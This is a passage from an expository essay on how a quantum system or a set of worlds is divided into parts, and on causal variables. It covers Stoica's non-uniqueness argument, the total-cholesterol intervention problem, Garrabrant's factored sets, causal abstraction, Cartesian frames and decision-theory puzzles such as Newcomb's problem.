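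Time evolution is one transformation that preserves the Hamiltonian, so it provides a physical example of the argument. Suppose two qubits have energy λ when they agree and −λ when they differ, and each starts in the state (0 + 1)/√2. They begin unentangled, and after a time of π/4λ (in units where ħ = 1) they are maximally entangled. We can instead keep the starting state and evolve the division backwards by the same amount of time. The Hamiltonian has the same form under this second division, but the starting state is maximally entangled. If the division were unique, time evolution would have to preserve it, and then its parts could never become entangled.

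Carroll and Singh's procedure, for example, scores a division only by its relation to the Hamiltonian, so any two divisions connected by one of these transformations get the same score. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) had already constructed a family of well-behaved divisions for a single Hamiltonian.

Stoica (2021), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, proves that the state doesn't single out one division either, provided the division is physically relevant. A division is physically relevant if some physically different states with the same energy probabilities look different in relation to it. Suppose a method assigns one division to today's state and another to tomorrow's, and that today's state looks different in relation to its division than tomorrow's does in relation to its own. Undoing one day of evolution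 on tomorrow's division gives a division that meets all of the method's conditions for today's state. In relation to this division, today's state looks the way tomorrow's will in relation to its own, so the method allows two different divisions for today's state.

The underlying reason is that a Hamiltonian and a state, with no preferred way of writing them down, contain only the energy levels and the probability of each, neither of which changes with time. Some structures are unique, such as the separation of the space into energy levels, but they can't be used to tell the state at one time from the state at another.

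### Replies to Stoica

A defender of Cotler and colleagues can answer that they never claimed uniqueness in this sense. They count two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both, and the divisions in Stoica's argument meet this condition. Stoica replies that a class of equivalent divisions includes some under which the same state has different amounts of entanglement. If we treat them all as one division, we can't describe the changes in entanglement that really occur.

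Both sides seem to be right about different questions. If the conjecture of Cotler and colleagues holds, we can learn from the spectrum that a system is, for example, a chain of ten qubits with certain interactions, but not what state the qubits are in now.

Daniel Ranard, who co-wrote *Locality from the Spectrum*, suggested another reply to Stoica. Suppose the Hilbert space has finitely many dimensions and no simple numerical relations hold among the energy levels. Given enough time, the system's evolution then comes as close as we like to every transformation that preserves the Hamiltonian. So the rival divisions are all approximately the same division at different times. Stoica accepts that in this case four-dimensional spacetime might emerge uniquely even though space at a given moment doesn't. Which moment is the present would still be ambiguous, but physicists who regard all times as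 equally real might not mind. However, the evolution might take an enormous time to come close to some of these transformations.

In 2025 Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio offered a unique tensor product structure as a counterexample, and Stoica's *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026) rejects it. If his theorem is correct, the test for any counterexample is whether a changing state would look different relative to the proposed division. He returned to the wider thesis in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism* (2026).

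Stoica himself thinks physicists need observables, along with their physical meaning, from the start. His view is similar to that of Zanardi and colleagues, but he treats observables as part of the description of the world, while Zanardi's group ties observables to what experimenters can control.

### Comparison with sets of worlds

Dynamics can also favour one factorisation of a set, as with the machine that sends 0 and 1 to 0, and 2 and 3 to 2. Stoica's argument helps explain when this is possible. If reshuffling the worlds and then applying the machine's rule always gives the same result as doing so in the opposite order, the reshuffling turns any factorisation into another that is related to the rule in the same way.

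A reversible rule is itself a reshuffling of this kind, so it can single out a factorisation only if each factor's next value depends on just one factor, which means the factors never interact. The reversible two-bit world doesn't meet this condition, and its old and new states give two factorisations that its rule doesn't distinguish.

The argument doesn't apply to the machine, because the machine's rule loses information and so isn't a reshuffling. Only two reshufflings are compatible with the rule, one of which changes nothing and the other of which exchanges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. Both preserve the low/high and even/odd variables. An isolated quantum system can't be exempt for this reason, because its evolution is always reversible.

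Entanglement, however, has no counterpart in a set of worlds. Every world gives a definite value to every factor in every factorisation. An entangled state, like a world, completely describes the whole, but neither part has a complete state of its own.

Dependence between variables looks similar, but it is a property of a probability distribution over worlds, and changing the variables doesn't always remove it. In the earlier case, for example, number, colour and grue were all correlated. By contrast, Liu and Sun show that a quantum state with four amplitudes always has some division into two qubits under which it is a product state.

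## Total cholesterol and descriptions at two levels

The factorisations compared so far rearrange the details of a world without losing any. People also use summaries that leave details out, such as the temperature of a gas or a country's inflation rate. A summary that is useful for prediction can still be a poor guide to action, and the usual example is total cholesterol.

### An ambiguous instruction

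Blood carries two main kinds of cholesterol. LDL promotes heart disease, HDL protects against it, and total cholesterol is their sum. (*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) also includes a third kind, VLDL, which we can ignore here.) *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, 2004) imagines researchers who observe that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and so recommend diets that lower it. The diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments that test them give very different results.

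Suppose a patient has an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 40, and their risk score is 2 × LDL − 3 × HDL (an invented formula). What happens to the score if we raise their total cholesterol from 160 to 180?

| What we hold fixed | New LDL | New HDL | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDL | 140 | 40 | +40 |
| LDL | 120 | 60 | −60 |
| the ratio of LDL to HDL | 135 | 45 | +15 |
| the difference between LDL and HDL | 130 | 50 | −10 |

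Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when its target value leaves the values of the underlying causes open. Its effect can be honestly reported as the whole range of possible effects, as an average weighted by how likely each way of reaching the target is, or as "can't tell". A randomised trial gives none of these, only a single figure that is correct for the diet in the trial. The data give no sign that another diet that changes total cholesterol by the same amount could have the opposite effect on the outcome.

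*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out a further ambiguity in what it means to intervene on a sum. The intervention might fix each component regardless of its usual causes, or it might only force the components to add up to a target. For example, one treatment might hold LDL and HDL at set levels whatever the patient eats, while another might keep the total constant but let diet shift the balance between them.

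### Why causal inference struggles

Spirtes and Scheines also give a version with probabilities. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, 73% have high LDL, so about 61% of the group get heart disease. But if we change somebody's total to medium, their chance of heart disease becomes either 10% or 80%, depending on how we change it.

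Pearl's method can also lead to a false causal conclusion. Suppose high HDL raises the chance of another disease from 0.2 to 0.9, and high LDL promotes a third disease. Researchers record these two diseases and total cholesterol, but not HDL or LDL. The diseases are independent, and both are correlated with the total. This is the pattern A → B ← C, with the total in the middle, so the researchers infer that changing the total would affect neither disease. However, a diet that raises the total by raising HDL makes the HDL-related disease far more common. Spirtes and Scheines would replace "no effect" with "can't tell" in such cases. This works in their simple examples, but they have no general algorithm.

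Adding LDL and HDL to the graph alongside total cholesterol brings back the earlier difficulty with a list of measurements and its mean. It also makes interventions inconsistent, because Pearl's operator could set the total to 180 while LDL and HDL still add up to 160.

Beckers and colleagues instead add the sum to the model as a constraint. Anyone who sets the total must then say which other equations to disconnect. If we disconnect only the equation for LDL, the whole change in the total must come from LDL. If we disconnect the equations for all the components, the intervention is ambiguous again.

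Intervening on a total is sometimes unambiguous. Suppose everybody with a medium total had a 0.3 chance of heart disease, whichever kind of cholesterol was high. Setting the total to medium would then have one definite effect on heart disease, though not on the disease that HDL causes. But Spirtes and Scheines note that the faithfulness assumption excludes this case. Under that assumption, the two probabilities could be equal only by coincidence, because the graph has separate arrows from HDL and LDL to heart disease. They have to relax the assumption to allow useful summaries.

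### Counterfactable variables

Garrabrant has a general test for whether it makes sense to change a variable. A variable is *counterfactable* if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. We can then change it in exactly one way, by giving those factors the values that match its new value and leaving the other factors unchanged.

Total cholesterol passes or fails depending on the factors. Here are two sets of four worlds, written as LDL/HDL.

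| Factors | Worlds | An ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LDL (110 or 120) and HDL (40 or 50) | 110/40, 110/50, 120/40, 120/50 | "set the total to 160" |
| total (160 or 240) and ratio (1:1 or 3:1) | 80/80, 120/40, 120/120, 180/60 | "set LDL to 120" |

In the first set, the history of the total contains both factors, but a total of 160 could be 110 + 50 or 120 + 40. The total is therefore not counterfactable. In the second set, the total is itself a factor, so it determines everything in its own history and is counterfactable. LDL is not counterfactable in this set, because an LDL of 120 could belong to a total of 160 with a ratio of 3:1 or to a total of 240 with a ratio of 1:1.

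The two rows cannot both be factorisations of the same finite grid of worlds. If LDL and HDL are factors, the lowest total occurs in only one world, where both are at their lowest, so it occurs with only one ratio. But if total and ratio were factors too, every total would have to occur with every ratio.

The conflict disappears if LDL and HDL can be any positive numbers, because any positive total can then occur with any positive ratio. This case falls under the infinite theory, and we can usually use probabilities to choose between the two pairs. The statistician Eugene Lukacs proved in 1955 that if LDL and HDL are independent, their total and ratio are independent only when LDL and HDL both follow gamma distributions with the same scale. Gamma distributions are the exception here, as Gaussians are when separating mixed voices.

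The ambiguity of changing grue showed that, with bits, one finite set of worlds is enough. Spirtes adds in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that someone who has only the XOR of two unconnected bits has no natural way to choose which bit to flip.

Garrabrant's test is strict, so he also defines a relative version. Let W be a variable that captures everything we care about. X is *counterfactable relative to* W if, given X, the factors in X's history are orthogonal to W. There may still be several ways to set X, but the choice between them makes no difference to W. For example, suppose the factors are LDL, HDL and the random error of a laboratory machine that measures only the total. The total is counterfactable relative to the machine's reading, because once we know the total, only the error affects the reading. It is not counterfactable relative to the risk score, which is 70 for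 110/50 and 120 for 120/40, although both total 160.

Spirtes doubts that our intuitions about which variables are real carry over to biology and the social sciences. On such an intuition, LDL and HDL are the real quantities, so only the first row of the table describes what doctors can do. But variables in these fields often describe the same region of space, so location doesn't separate them. We also rarely know in advance which variable a treatment manipulates. One drug might change LDL alone, and he wouldn't be surprised if another changed the total and left the difference between LDL and HDL the same.

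### Tar, cancer and "bad stuff"

Garrabrant makes a similar point about a standard example of Pearl's, in which smoking deposits tar in the lungs and the tar causes cancer. He asks what would happen if researchers had instead recorded the total "bad stuff" in the body, tar and cancer together, and the ratio of tar to cancer. Both new variables depend on both old ones, so neither can be the step between smoking and cancer, as tar is. Researchers using Pearl's method would then reason from the wrong variables.

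The researchers' choice of variables matters less in a factored set, because they can compute tar and cancer from the total and the ratio, just as people who think in terms of grue can compute colour. But they need both the total and the ratio to do this. Researchers who recorded only the total, like those who studied cholesterol, couldn't recover tar from it.

### What replaces Pearl's operator

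Most events we might want to bring about are not counterfactable. Garrabrant attributes this to their lack of detail. "The total is 160" includes both "LDL is 110 and HDL is 50" and "LDL is 120 and HDL is 40", each of which we could bring about in only one way. So in 2022 he proposed first replacing the event with a more specific one that is counterfactable and depends on no additional factors, and then changing the factors to match it.

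The result depends on how we choose the specific event. Suppose we want a wet pavement in the earlier example, whose three factors are the weather and the pavement's response to each kind of weather.

| Rule | More specific event | Chance of rain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| evidential | one setting of all three factors, drawn from those that make the pavement wet, according to their probabilities | 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79 |
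| causal | the pavement would be wet in either weather | 0.3 |

The evidential rule gives the same probabilities as learning that the pavement is wet. The causal rule gives the same answer as Pearl's operator, because it leaves the rain unchanged. But stating the causal rule requires the causal graph from which Garrabrant built the factored set. The factors alone don't determine which rule to use, and he thinks neither is right in general.

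A reader objected that almost anything on Earth could have influenced a real event, so its history is enormous. To be counterfactable, the event would have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some time. Garrabrant replied that histories shrink if we take what has already happened as given, or if we care only about a coarse W. He also suggested treating counterfactability as a matter of degree. These answers make the idea more usable, but they make the permissible interventions depend on what somebody knows and cares about.

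### Factored space models

*Factored space models*, published in December 2024, restates the theory in the language of probability, mainly to handle deterministic variables like total cholesterol. Garrabrant and colleagues define a *factored space* as a finite set of worlds written as a product, so each world is a list with one entry per factor. They call these entries *background variables* and say one variable is *derived* from another if the other's value determines it. A *factored space model* adds the map, described earlier, from worlds to observations. History, structural independence and "before" (which the paper calls structural time) work as in the original theory. When a graph is converted into a factored space, structural independence between its nodes matches d-separation, and "strictly before" matches "is an ancestor of".

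Garrabrant and colleagues explain the order by imagining that someone reveals the background variables one at a time. If X is before Y, they argue, X's value is settled no later than Y's. This is correct only if a variable counts as settled when its whole history is known. Suppose X is a bit, a, and Y is 1 exactly when a and a second bit, b, are both 1. If b is revealed first and is 0, we know that Y is 0 before we know X.

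In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a sender encrypts a message by taking its XOR with a string of random bits. Because the bits are fair, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from the result, even though the histories of the two overlap. They conclude that independence means one variable carries no information about another, while structural independence means the two share no source of randomness.

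We can apply the framework to cholesterol by giving heart disease one background variable for each combination of HDL and LDL.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| HDL | HDL |
| LDL | LDL |
| total | HDL, LDL |
| heart disease | HDL, LDL, four response variables |

Total cholesterol is strictly before heart disease, but setting the total has no definite effect on heart disease. So even when the derived order is correct, it doesn't show what we can usefully change, and we also need the test for counterfactability.

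The framework does better than the graph when heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. We can give heart disease three response variables, one for each level of the total. Given the total, heart disease depends on just one of these variables, so it is structurally independent of HDL and LDL. The total is therefore counterfactable relative to heart disease, and we don't have to treat this as a numerical coincidence.

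The paper covers only finite sample spaces, and it defines independence and order but no counterpart to Pearl's do-operator. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the philosophical case for the name "structural time" to other work. They express interest in applying the ideas to neural networks but don't develop this. A modeller still has to supply the background variables.

### Two models and a map

*Causal abstraction* uses a separate causal model for each level. One map translates states of the detailed model into states of the summary model, and a second map translates the interventions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) states the central requirement. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome should give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the summary model.

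*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) uses cholesterol as an example in which a summary model fails to match a detailed one. In the summary model, raising LDL by 20 and raising HDL by 20 are the same intervention, setting total cholesterol to 180. In the detailed model, raising LDL moves the patient's risk score from 120 to 160, while raising HDL moves it from 120 to 60. The summary model can make only one prediction for both, so it must be wrong by at least 50 for at least one of them. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch the *abstraction error*.

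The error depends on which interventions we allow. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) therefore requires the modeller to state how people will carry out each high-level intervention, for example by using only diets that have similar effects on LDL and HDL. If all patients have an LDL-to-HDL ratio of 3:1 and every diet preserves it, the risk score is exactly 0.75 times the total, and the error is zero. With a ratio of 1:1, the score is −0.5 times the total, so raising the total lowers the patient's risk.

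A treatment may produce a given total in a different way than nature does. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) therefore requires two sets of probabilities, one for how each high-level value arises by itself and one for how an intervention produces it. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, the chance of heart disease at a medium total is 61% under the natural mixture and 10% under a diet that always works through HDL.

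A summary model may not exist without such information. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, for one natural set of interventions, no causal graph of total cholesterol and heart disease is adequate.

Researchers usually restrict the map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes *constructive* abstraction, in which each high-level variable summarises its own block of low-level variables and the blocks don't overlap. Total cholesterol can summarise the block containing LDL and HDL, but the ratio would need the same block, so a constructive abstraction can't include both. It can't include the total and HDL together either, although doctors often look at both. A factored space has no such restriction, because all of these are variables on the same worlds.

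Blocks may also be too rigid for neural networks, where a meaningful variable can be spread over many neurons that also carry other variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives this as a reason to allow more general interventions than setting individual low-level variables. But a successful match between the levels proves less when we allow more freedom in how to match them. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) starts from a definition that accepts any map covering all the high-level values, so consistency must be checked separately.

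Causal abstraction does have an advantage when we want to act. Each model has its own interventions, so we can reason at the high level without returning to the details each time. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) prove that if a high-level graph is a consistent abstraction, conclusions drawn from it using Pearl's rules of intervention also hold at the low level, even with unobserved common causes. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that researchers need two models only because they can't put a summary and its details in one graph.

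### Coarse variables or rival factorisations

A doctor may describe a patient by total cholesterol, while a biochemist describes the same patient by LDL and HDL. The biochemist can compute the total from LDL and HDL, but the doctor can't recover them from the total. If LDL and HDL are factors, the total is a coarse variable within the biochemist's factorisation, and the doctor's description doesn't require a second one.

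The coarse level can also have its own factorisation. Suppose the doctor records total cholesterol and total lung capacity, and the biochemist records LDL, HDL and the capacity of each lung. If the biochemist's four variables are factors, the doctor's two have disjoint histories, so every combination of the two totals is possible. The totals therefore factorise a smaller set of worlds, which differ only in those totals. The two factorisations are compatible because they divide different sets and the doctor's follows from the biochemist's.

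Total cholesterol and the ratio are a real rival to LDL and HDL, because each pair can be calculated from the other. The existence of levels therefore doesn't show that the world has several factorisations. Showing that requires two descriptions that both keep all the information and have equally good claims to supply the factors.

Spirtes's drugs might seem to provide such a case. Drug A raises only LDL, which suggests LDL and HDL as the factors. Drug B raises the total without changing the difference, which suggests the total and the difference. Someone who believes in a single factorisation can answer by making the doses the factors. For a patient with known starting levels, HDL then depends only on the dose of B and the difference only on the dose of A, while LDL and the total depend on both. Neither drug by itself suggested pairing HDL with the difference. But this answer works only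 for these two drugs, and a third could add a factor that affects all four variables.

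## Agents that predict themselves and each other

A coarse summary can cause more trouble when an agent uses it to decide what to do. Filan gave Garrabrant the example of a Go player who forecasts the result of a move, plays the move because of the forecast, and turns out to be right. If the forecast is a summary of the result, it depends on the result. But the result depends on the move, which depends on the forecast, so the result seems to be one of its own causes.

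Causal graphs exclude such loops because a loop leaves nowhere to start calculating. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* illustrates this with a traveller who leaves at 9 p.m. and arrives at 8 p.m. the same evening. What happens at 8 depends on the traveller's state, which depends on what happens at 9, which depends on what happens at 8.

### The forecast as a coarse result

Garrabrant's essay *Saving Time* (MIRI, 2021), which introduced his work on factored sets, calls agency "time travel" because an agent chooses an action for its consequences, as if the future could affect the past. To remove this loop, he distinguishes the agent's model of the consequences from the consequences themselves. The model leaves out most of the detail, so it is a coarse version of what happens. A coarse version, like the temperature of a gas, can't come strictly after the detail it summarises.

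Suppose our player forecasts whether the decisive fight will be on the left or right of the board. The player then attacks at one of two points on that side, and the opponent chooses one of two replies. If we take the side, the point and the reply as factors, the histories are as follows.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| forecast | side |
| move | side, point |
| result | side, point, reply |

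The forecast is strictly before the move, which is strictly before the result. The forecast is also a function of the result, since anyone who sees the final position can tell where the fight was. This doesn't create a loop, because being a function of the result doesn't put the forecast after it.

Because the coarse forecast is a function of the detailed result, a causal graph would instead have an arrow from the result to the forecast, even though the forecast comes first. Reversing the arrow brings back the problem of copies, since we could add a second forecast after the result.

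Real players also misread the board. Garrabrant told Filan that a noisy forecast wouldn't strictly come before the result. This is true of a spectator's forecast, because the spectator's misreading affects the forecast but not the game. But a player's misreading also affects where the player attacks, so it usually belongs to the history of the result too. A forecast that an agent acts on can therefore come before the result even when it is wrong.

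### Newcomb's problem

Garrabrant's other examples come from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor called Omega offers an agent two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and Omega has put $1,000,000 in it only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
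| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. But only two of the table's four worlds are possible if Omega never makes a mistake. The agent either takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000, or takes both and gets $1,000. Of these two, taking only the opaque box is better. Which action is better therefore depends on whether we treat the agent's choice and the box's contents as two factors or as one.

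Garrabrant told Filan that if Omega predicts perfectly, a single variable determines both how Omega fills the box and what the agent takes. This variable has one place in what he calls logical time. The problem feels like a loop only because, in physical time, Omega fills the box before the agent decides.

A real loop can arise if the agent sees the prediction. Suppose an agent reads what Omega predicts and always does the opposite. No possible world contains both this agent and a correct prediction, so there is nothing to factorise. Garrabrant concludes that any prediction an agent can examine must leave something out. He adds that an agent's computation can't contain a complete simulation of itself. In this case, the prediction would have to leave out the choice itself, not just the details of the computation, because the agent does the opposite of whatever choice is predicted.

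Loops can also involve two agents that predict each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Two such programs, known as FairBots, cooperate with each other. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S.

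Each program's cooperation then seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant considered saying that the order depends on which program's point of view we take. But he thought the loop was important to the situation, and he wasn't sure which direction belonged to which program. He would rather say that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the detailed run of either program.

It is hard to turn this into a factored set. The proof exists in every logically possible world, so its existence is a constant with an empty history. To give it a place in the order, we would have to include worlds without the proof. Christiano's suggestion about impossible worlds would allow this, because someone who hasn't yet found the proof can regard its existence as an open question. But the factorisation would then describe that person's state of knowledge rather than the two programs.

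### Cartesian frames

Before factored sets, Garrabrant worked on a theory that takes the division between agent and environment as its starting point. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds W as three things:

- a set A of options for the agent
- a set E of states of the environment
- a function that gives a world a · e for every option a and state e

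The Newcomb table is a Cartesian frame with two options and two states. A Cartesian frame formally separates the agent from its environment and lets the agent choose freely. It is named after Descartes because he separated mind from world.

Another example concerns a driver who values each outcome as follows.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
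| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The seaside road makes her late only if it rains, and has a good view only in sunshine. The country road always gets her there on time with a good view.

The theory treats two options as one if they have the same result in every state, and two states as one if every option has the same result in both. So the size of a frame depends on how finely we describe the worlds. If we record only whether the driver is on time, the highway and the country road become the same option, and cloud and sun become the same state.

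One set of worlds can have many frames. Suppose a frame has two options and two states, and each of the worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3 appears once in its table. There are six such frames, ignoring the order of the rows and columns, because there are three ways to factorise the set into two yes-or-no questions, and for each way there are two choices of which question the agent answers.

In other frames, some worlds appear more than once or not at all, as in Garrabrant's models. A model with two factors is a Cartesian frame that doesn't record which factor is the agent's. Swapping the rows and columns of the driver's table would make the weather the agent and the driver part of its environment, but the factored set would be the same.

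Garrabrant thinks factored sets capture time and Cartesian frames mostly don't. He also told Filan that he disliked having to treat the product of options and states as basic. He wanted to derive it from something simpler, which led him to orthogonality.

### Teams and subagents

Frames are useful for comparing agents of different sizes. Suppose Ann and Ben are planning a trip. Ann chooses the coast or the mountains, Ben chooses road or rail, and the weather is wet or dry. This gives eight worlds and at least three frames.

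| Agent | Chooses | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| the team | destination, transport | weather |
| Ann | destination | transport, weather |
| Ben | transport | destination, weather |

Ann is a *subagent* of the team. In general, one frame's agent is a subagent of another's if we can describe the larger agent's option as the joint result of what the smaller agent does and what others do. The smaller agent's environment then contains both those others and the larger agent's environment. Equivalently, whatever the state of its environment, the smaller agent's choices lead to worlds by way of the larger agent's options.

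An agent that gives up some of its options also becomes a subagent of its former self. For example, if the driver commits to avoiding the country road, she is a subagent of the driver who could still take it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can obtain every subagent by having the larger agent give up some options, if necessary, and then dividing control over the rest between the subagent and others.

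The frames for Ann, Ben and the team all fit a single factorisation with destination, transport and weather as its factors. They differ only in which factors belong to the agent. So having many frames for the same worlds doesn't by itself show that those worlds need several factorisations.

Garrabrant also gave Filan a definition of subagents for factored sets. Let D be the choice of a team, C the choice of a possible member, and W everything we care about. C is a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to W given D. For example, suppose three people vote in secret and announce only the majority's decision. If the votes affect the outside world only through the announcement, each vote is orthogonal to W given the announcement. If one of them leaks her vote to a journalist and this changes something we care about, her vote is no longer orthogonal to W given the announcement.

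However, orthogonality is symmetric. If a vote is orthogonal to the outside world given the announcement, then the outside world is also orthogonal to the vote, and so counts as a subagent of the committee relative to that vote. Filan suggested restricting which variables can be agents. Garrabrant saw no good reason to, because he wanted to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. He admitted he was more confused about how to define agents after developing factored sets than before.

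### What an agent can take as given

A frame lets an agent choose freely, but agents usually also learn something before they choose. Garrabrant therefore defines *embedded observation*, a form of observation for agents that are part of the world they observe. Let A be the agent's choice, E a set of worlds in which some fact is true, and W everything the agent cares about. Then A observes E relative to W under two conditions:

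- *No influence*: A is orthogonal to whether E is true.
- *Nothing at stake otherwise*: given that E is false, A is orthogonal to W.

An agent that meets both conditions can safely assume that E is true. It can't change whether E is true, and if E is false, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about.

Suppose an agent sees a coin land and raises its left or right hand. If the only factors are the coin and the hand, the agent doesn't observe heads in Garrabrant's sense, because the choice of hand also matters when the coin lands tails. We need a separate factor for what the agent would do in each case. The agent's plan for heads then counts as observing heads, because it doesn't influence the coin and makes no difference if the coin lands tails. This works only if W contains the coin and the hand actually raised, but not what the agent would have done if the coin had landed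 the other way.

Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem violates the no-influence condition. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. If Omega is always right, the factors can be the agent's plan for seeing the large box full and its plan for seeing it empty.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Large box | Agent receives |
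|---|---|---|---|
| take only that box | take only that box | full | $1,000,000 |
| take only that box | take both | full | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take only that box | empty | $0 |
| take both | take both | empty | $1,000 |

What an agent plans to do if it sees a full box determines whether the box is full, so the plan and the box's contents are not orthogonal. Even an agent that sees $1,000,000 in the box can't treat the money as fixed regardless of its plan, because if it planned to take both boxes, the box would be empty.

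If we treat the contents as already fixed when the agent looks and make them a separate factor, the no-influence condition holds, but we have to give up the assumption that Omega is always right. Every combination of factor values has to be possible, so this factorisation includes a world in which Omega fills the box for an agent that takes both.

*Counterfactual mugging*, a problem due to Vladimir Nesov, violates the other condition. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails.

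| Coin | Would pay after tails | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| tails | yes | −$100 |
| tails | no | $0 |
| heads | yes | $10,000 |
| heads | no | $0 |

The agent can't influence the coin, but if it lands heads, the agent gets $10,000 only if it would have paid after tails. Its choice about paying therefore matters even if the coin lands heads, so the agent can't safely assume tails, even after seeing it. An agent that would pay gains $4,950 on average, compared with nothing for one that wouldn't.

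Someone who thinks a rational agent should disregard the heads worlds after seeing tails will find this definition too strict. The agent does observe the coin in the ordinary sense, but Garrabrant uses "observe" only for what an agent can safely take for granted. His definition clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

### The case for several factorisations

An agent deciding what to do treats its own choice as free, and so as a factor. This is a problem for a single factorisation because someone else may be predicting that choice. Suppose the predictor, Omega, is sometimes wrong, and consider three yes-or-no variables: the agent's choice, Omega's prediction, and whether Omega errs. Any two determine the third, as with number, colour and grue.

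| Factors | Derived variable | Order |
|---|---|---|
| choice, error | prediction | choice is strictly before prediction |
| prediction, error | choice | prediction is strictly before choice |
| choice, prediction | error | neither is before the other |

Choice and prediction can't both be factors, because Omega's predictions would then carry no information about the choice. So we have to derive one from the other. The deliberating agent will prefer to derive the prediction from its choice. A physicist who simulates the atoms and sees Omega fill the box before the agent decides will prefer to derive the choice from the prediction. A pluralist would say that each has the right factorisation for their purpose.

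Two people who predict each other well face the same difficulty. Each can treat their own choice as a factor and derive the other's from it, but a single factorisation can't include both choices as separate factors.

Garrabrant's method can sometimes distinguish the agent's factorisation from the physicist's. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box in 70% of trials, and Omega is wrong 10% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. Omega then predicts one box in 66% of trials, with an error rate of 4.5%, and both boxes in the other 34%, with an error rate of 20.6%. The error is independent of the choice but not of the prediction, so the data fit only the agent's factorisation. If Omega's error rate were instead the same for both predictions, the data would favour the physicist's. If the agent made each choice half the time, the data would fit both factorisations.

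This weakens the argument for pluralism, but a physicist has reasons other than independence for saying that the box is filled first. The essay accepts that "before" may have several meanings, one from an agent's perspective and another from that of physics. Garrabrant told Filan that, within an agent, the fact that it will eat some food can cause it to drive to the shop, although the drive comes first in physical time.

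New information can also change the order. Garrabrant defines X as before Y *given E* if the conditional history of X given E is contained in that of Y. Suppose a lever connects a spout to either a hot tap or a cold tap. Let "taps" be the positions of both taps, and "flow" be whether water comes out of the spout.

| What we know | History of taps | History of flow | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | hot tap, cold tap | hot tap, cold tap, lever | taps strictly before flow |
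| the lever is set to hot | hot tap, cold tap | hot tap | flow strictly before taps |

The order reverses because, once we know the lever's position, the flow depends only on the hot tap, while "taps" still includes the cold one. Garrabrant isn't sure whether this conditional order matters philosophically, but he hopes it could help remove causal loops.

He also suggested to Filan that it might help to define agency. An agent could be a system whose internal order conflicts with the order of physics, or in which orders under different conditions tend to conflict. He called this "a vague hope", and no later publication seems to have developed it by October 2026. The definition needs more work, because the order of the taps reverses when we learn the position of the lever, even though the plumbing contains no agent. The taps are also a weak argument for pluralism, because both orders come from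 the same three factors.

### One factorisation with coarse variables

Garrabrant's preferred remedy for loops needs only one factorisation. In Newcomb's problem, he wants to say that an abstract version of the action comes before the filling of the box. We can express this with two factors, the agent's plan (to take one box or both) and the details of how it carries out the plan. For a perfect predictor, the histories are as follows.

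| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| plan | plan |
| contents of the opaque box | plan |
| action in full detail | plan, details |

The agent and the physicist are talking about different variables, so both can be right while using the same factorisation. The agent says its decision doesn't come after the filling of the box, which is true if "decision" means the plan. The physicist is also right that the filling comes before the action, if "action" means the detailed movements.

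The model works less well for an imperfect predictor. Omega's error is then another factor in the history of the contents, so the plan is strictly before the contents. But if the agent can't see into the box, the error doesn't affect what it does, so the contents are no longer before the action. The derived order still has no loop, but it no longer fully matches the physical order, in which the contents come before the action.

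The plan also may not be a factor at all, since an agent's plans have causes, such as its upbringing and the state of its brain. If the true factors are the initial conditions of the universe, the plan is a derived variable with a very large history.

This needn't matter if none of those initial conditions also affects what the agent regards as independent of its choice. We can then treat the agent's choice and environment as separate factors of a coarser set of worlds. This coarser factorisation is compatible with the detailed one, just as a doctor's description of a patient can be compatible with a biochemist's.

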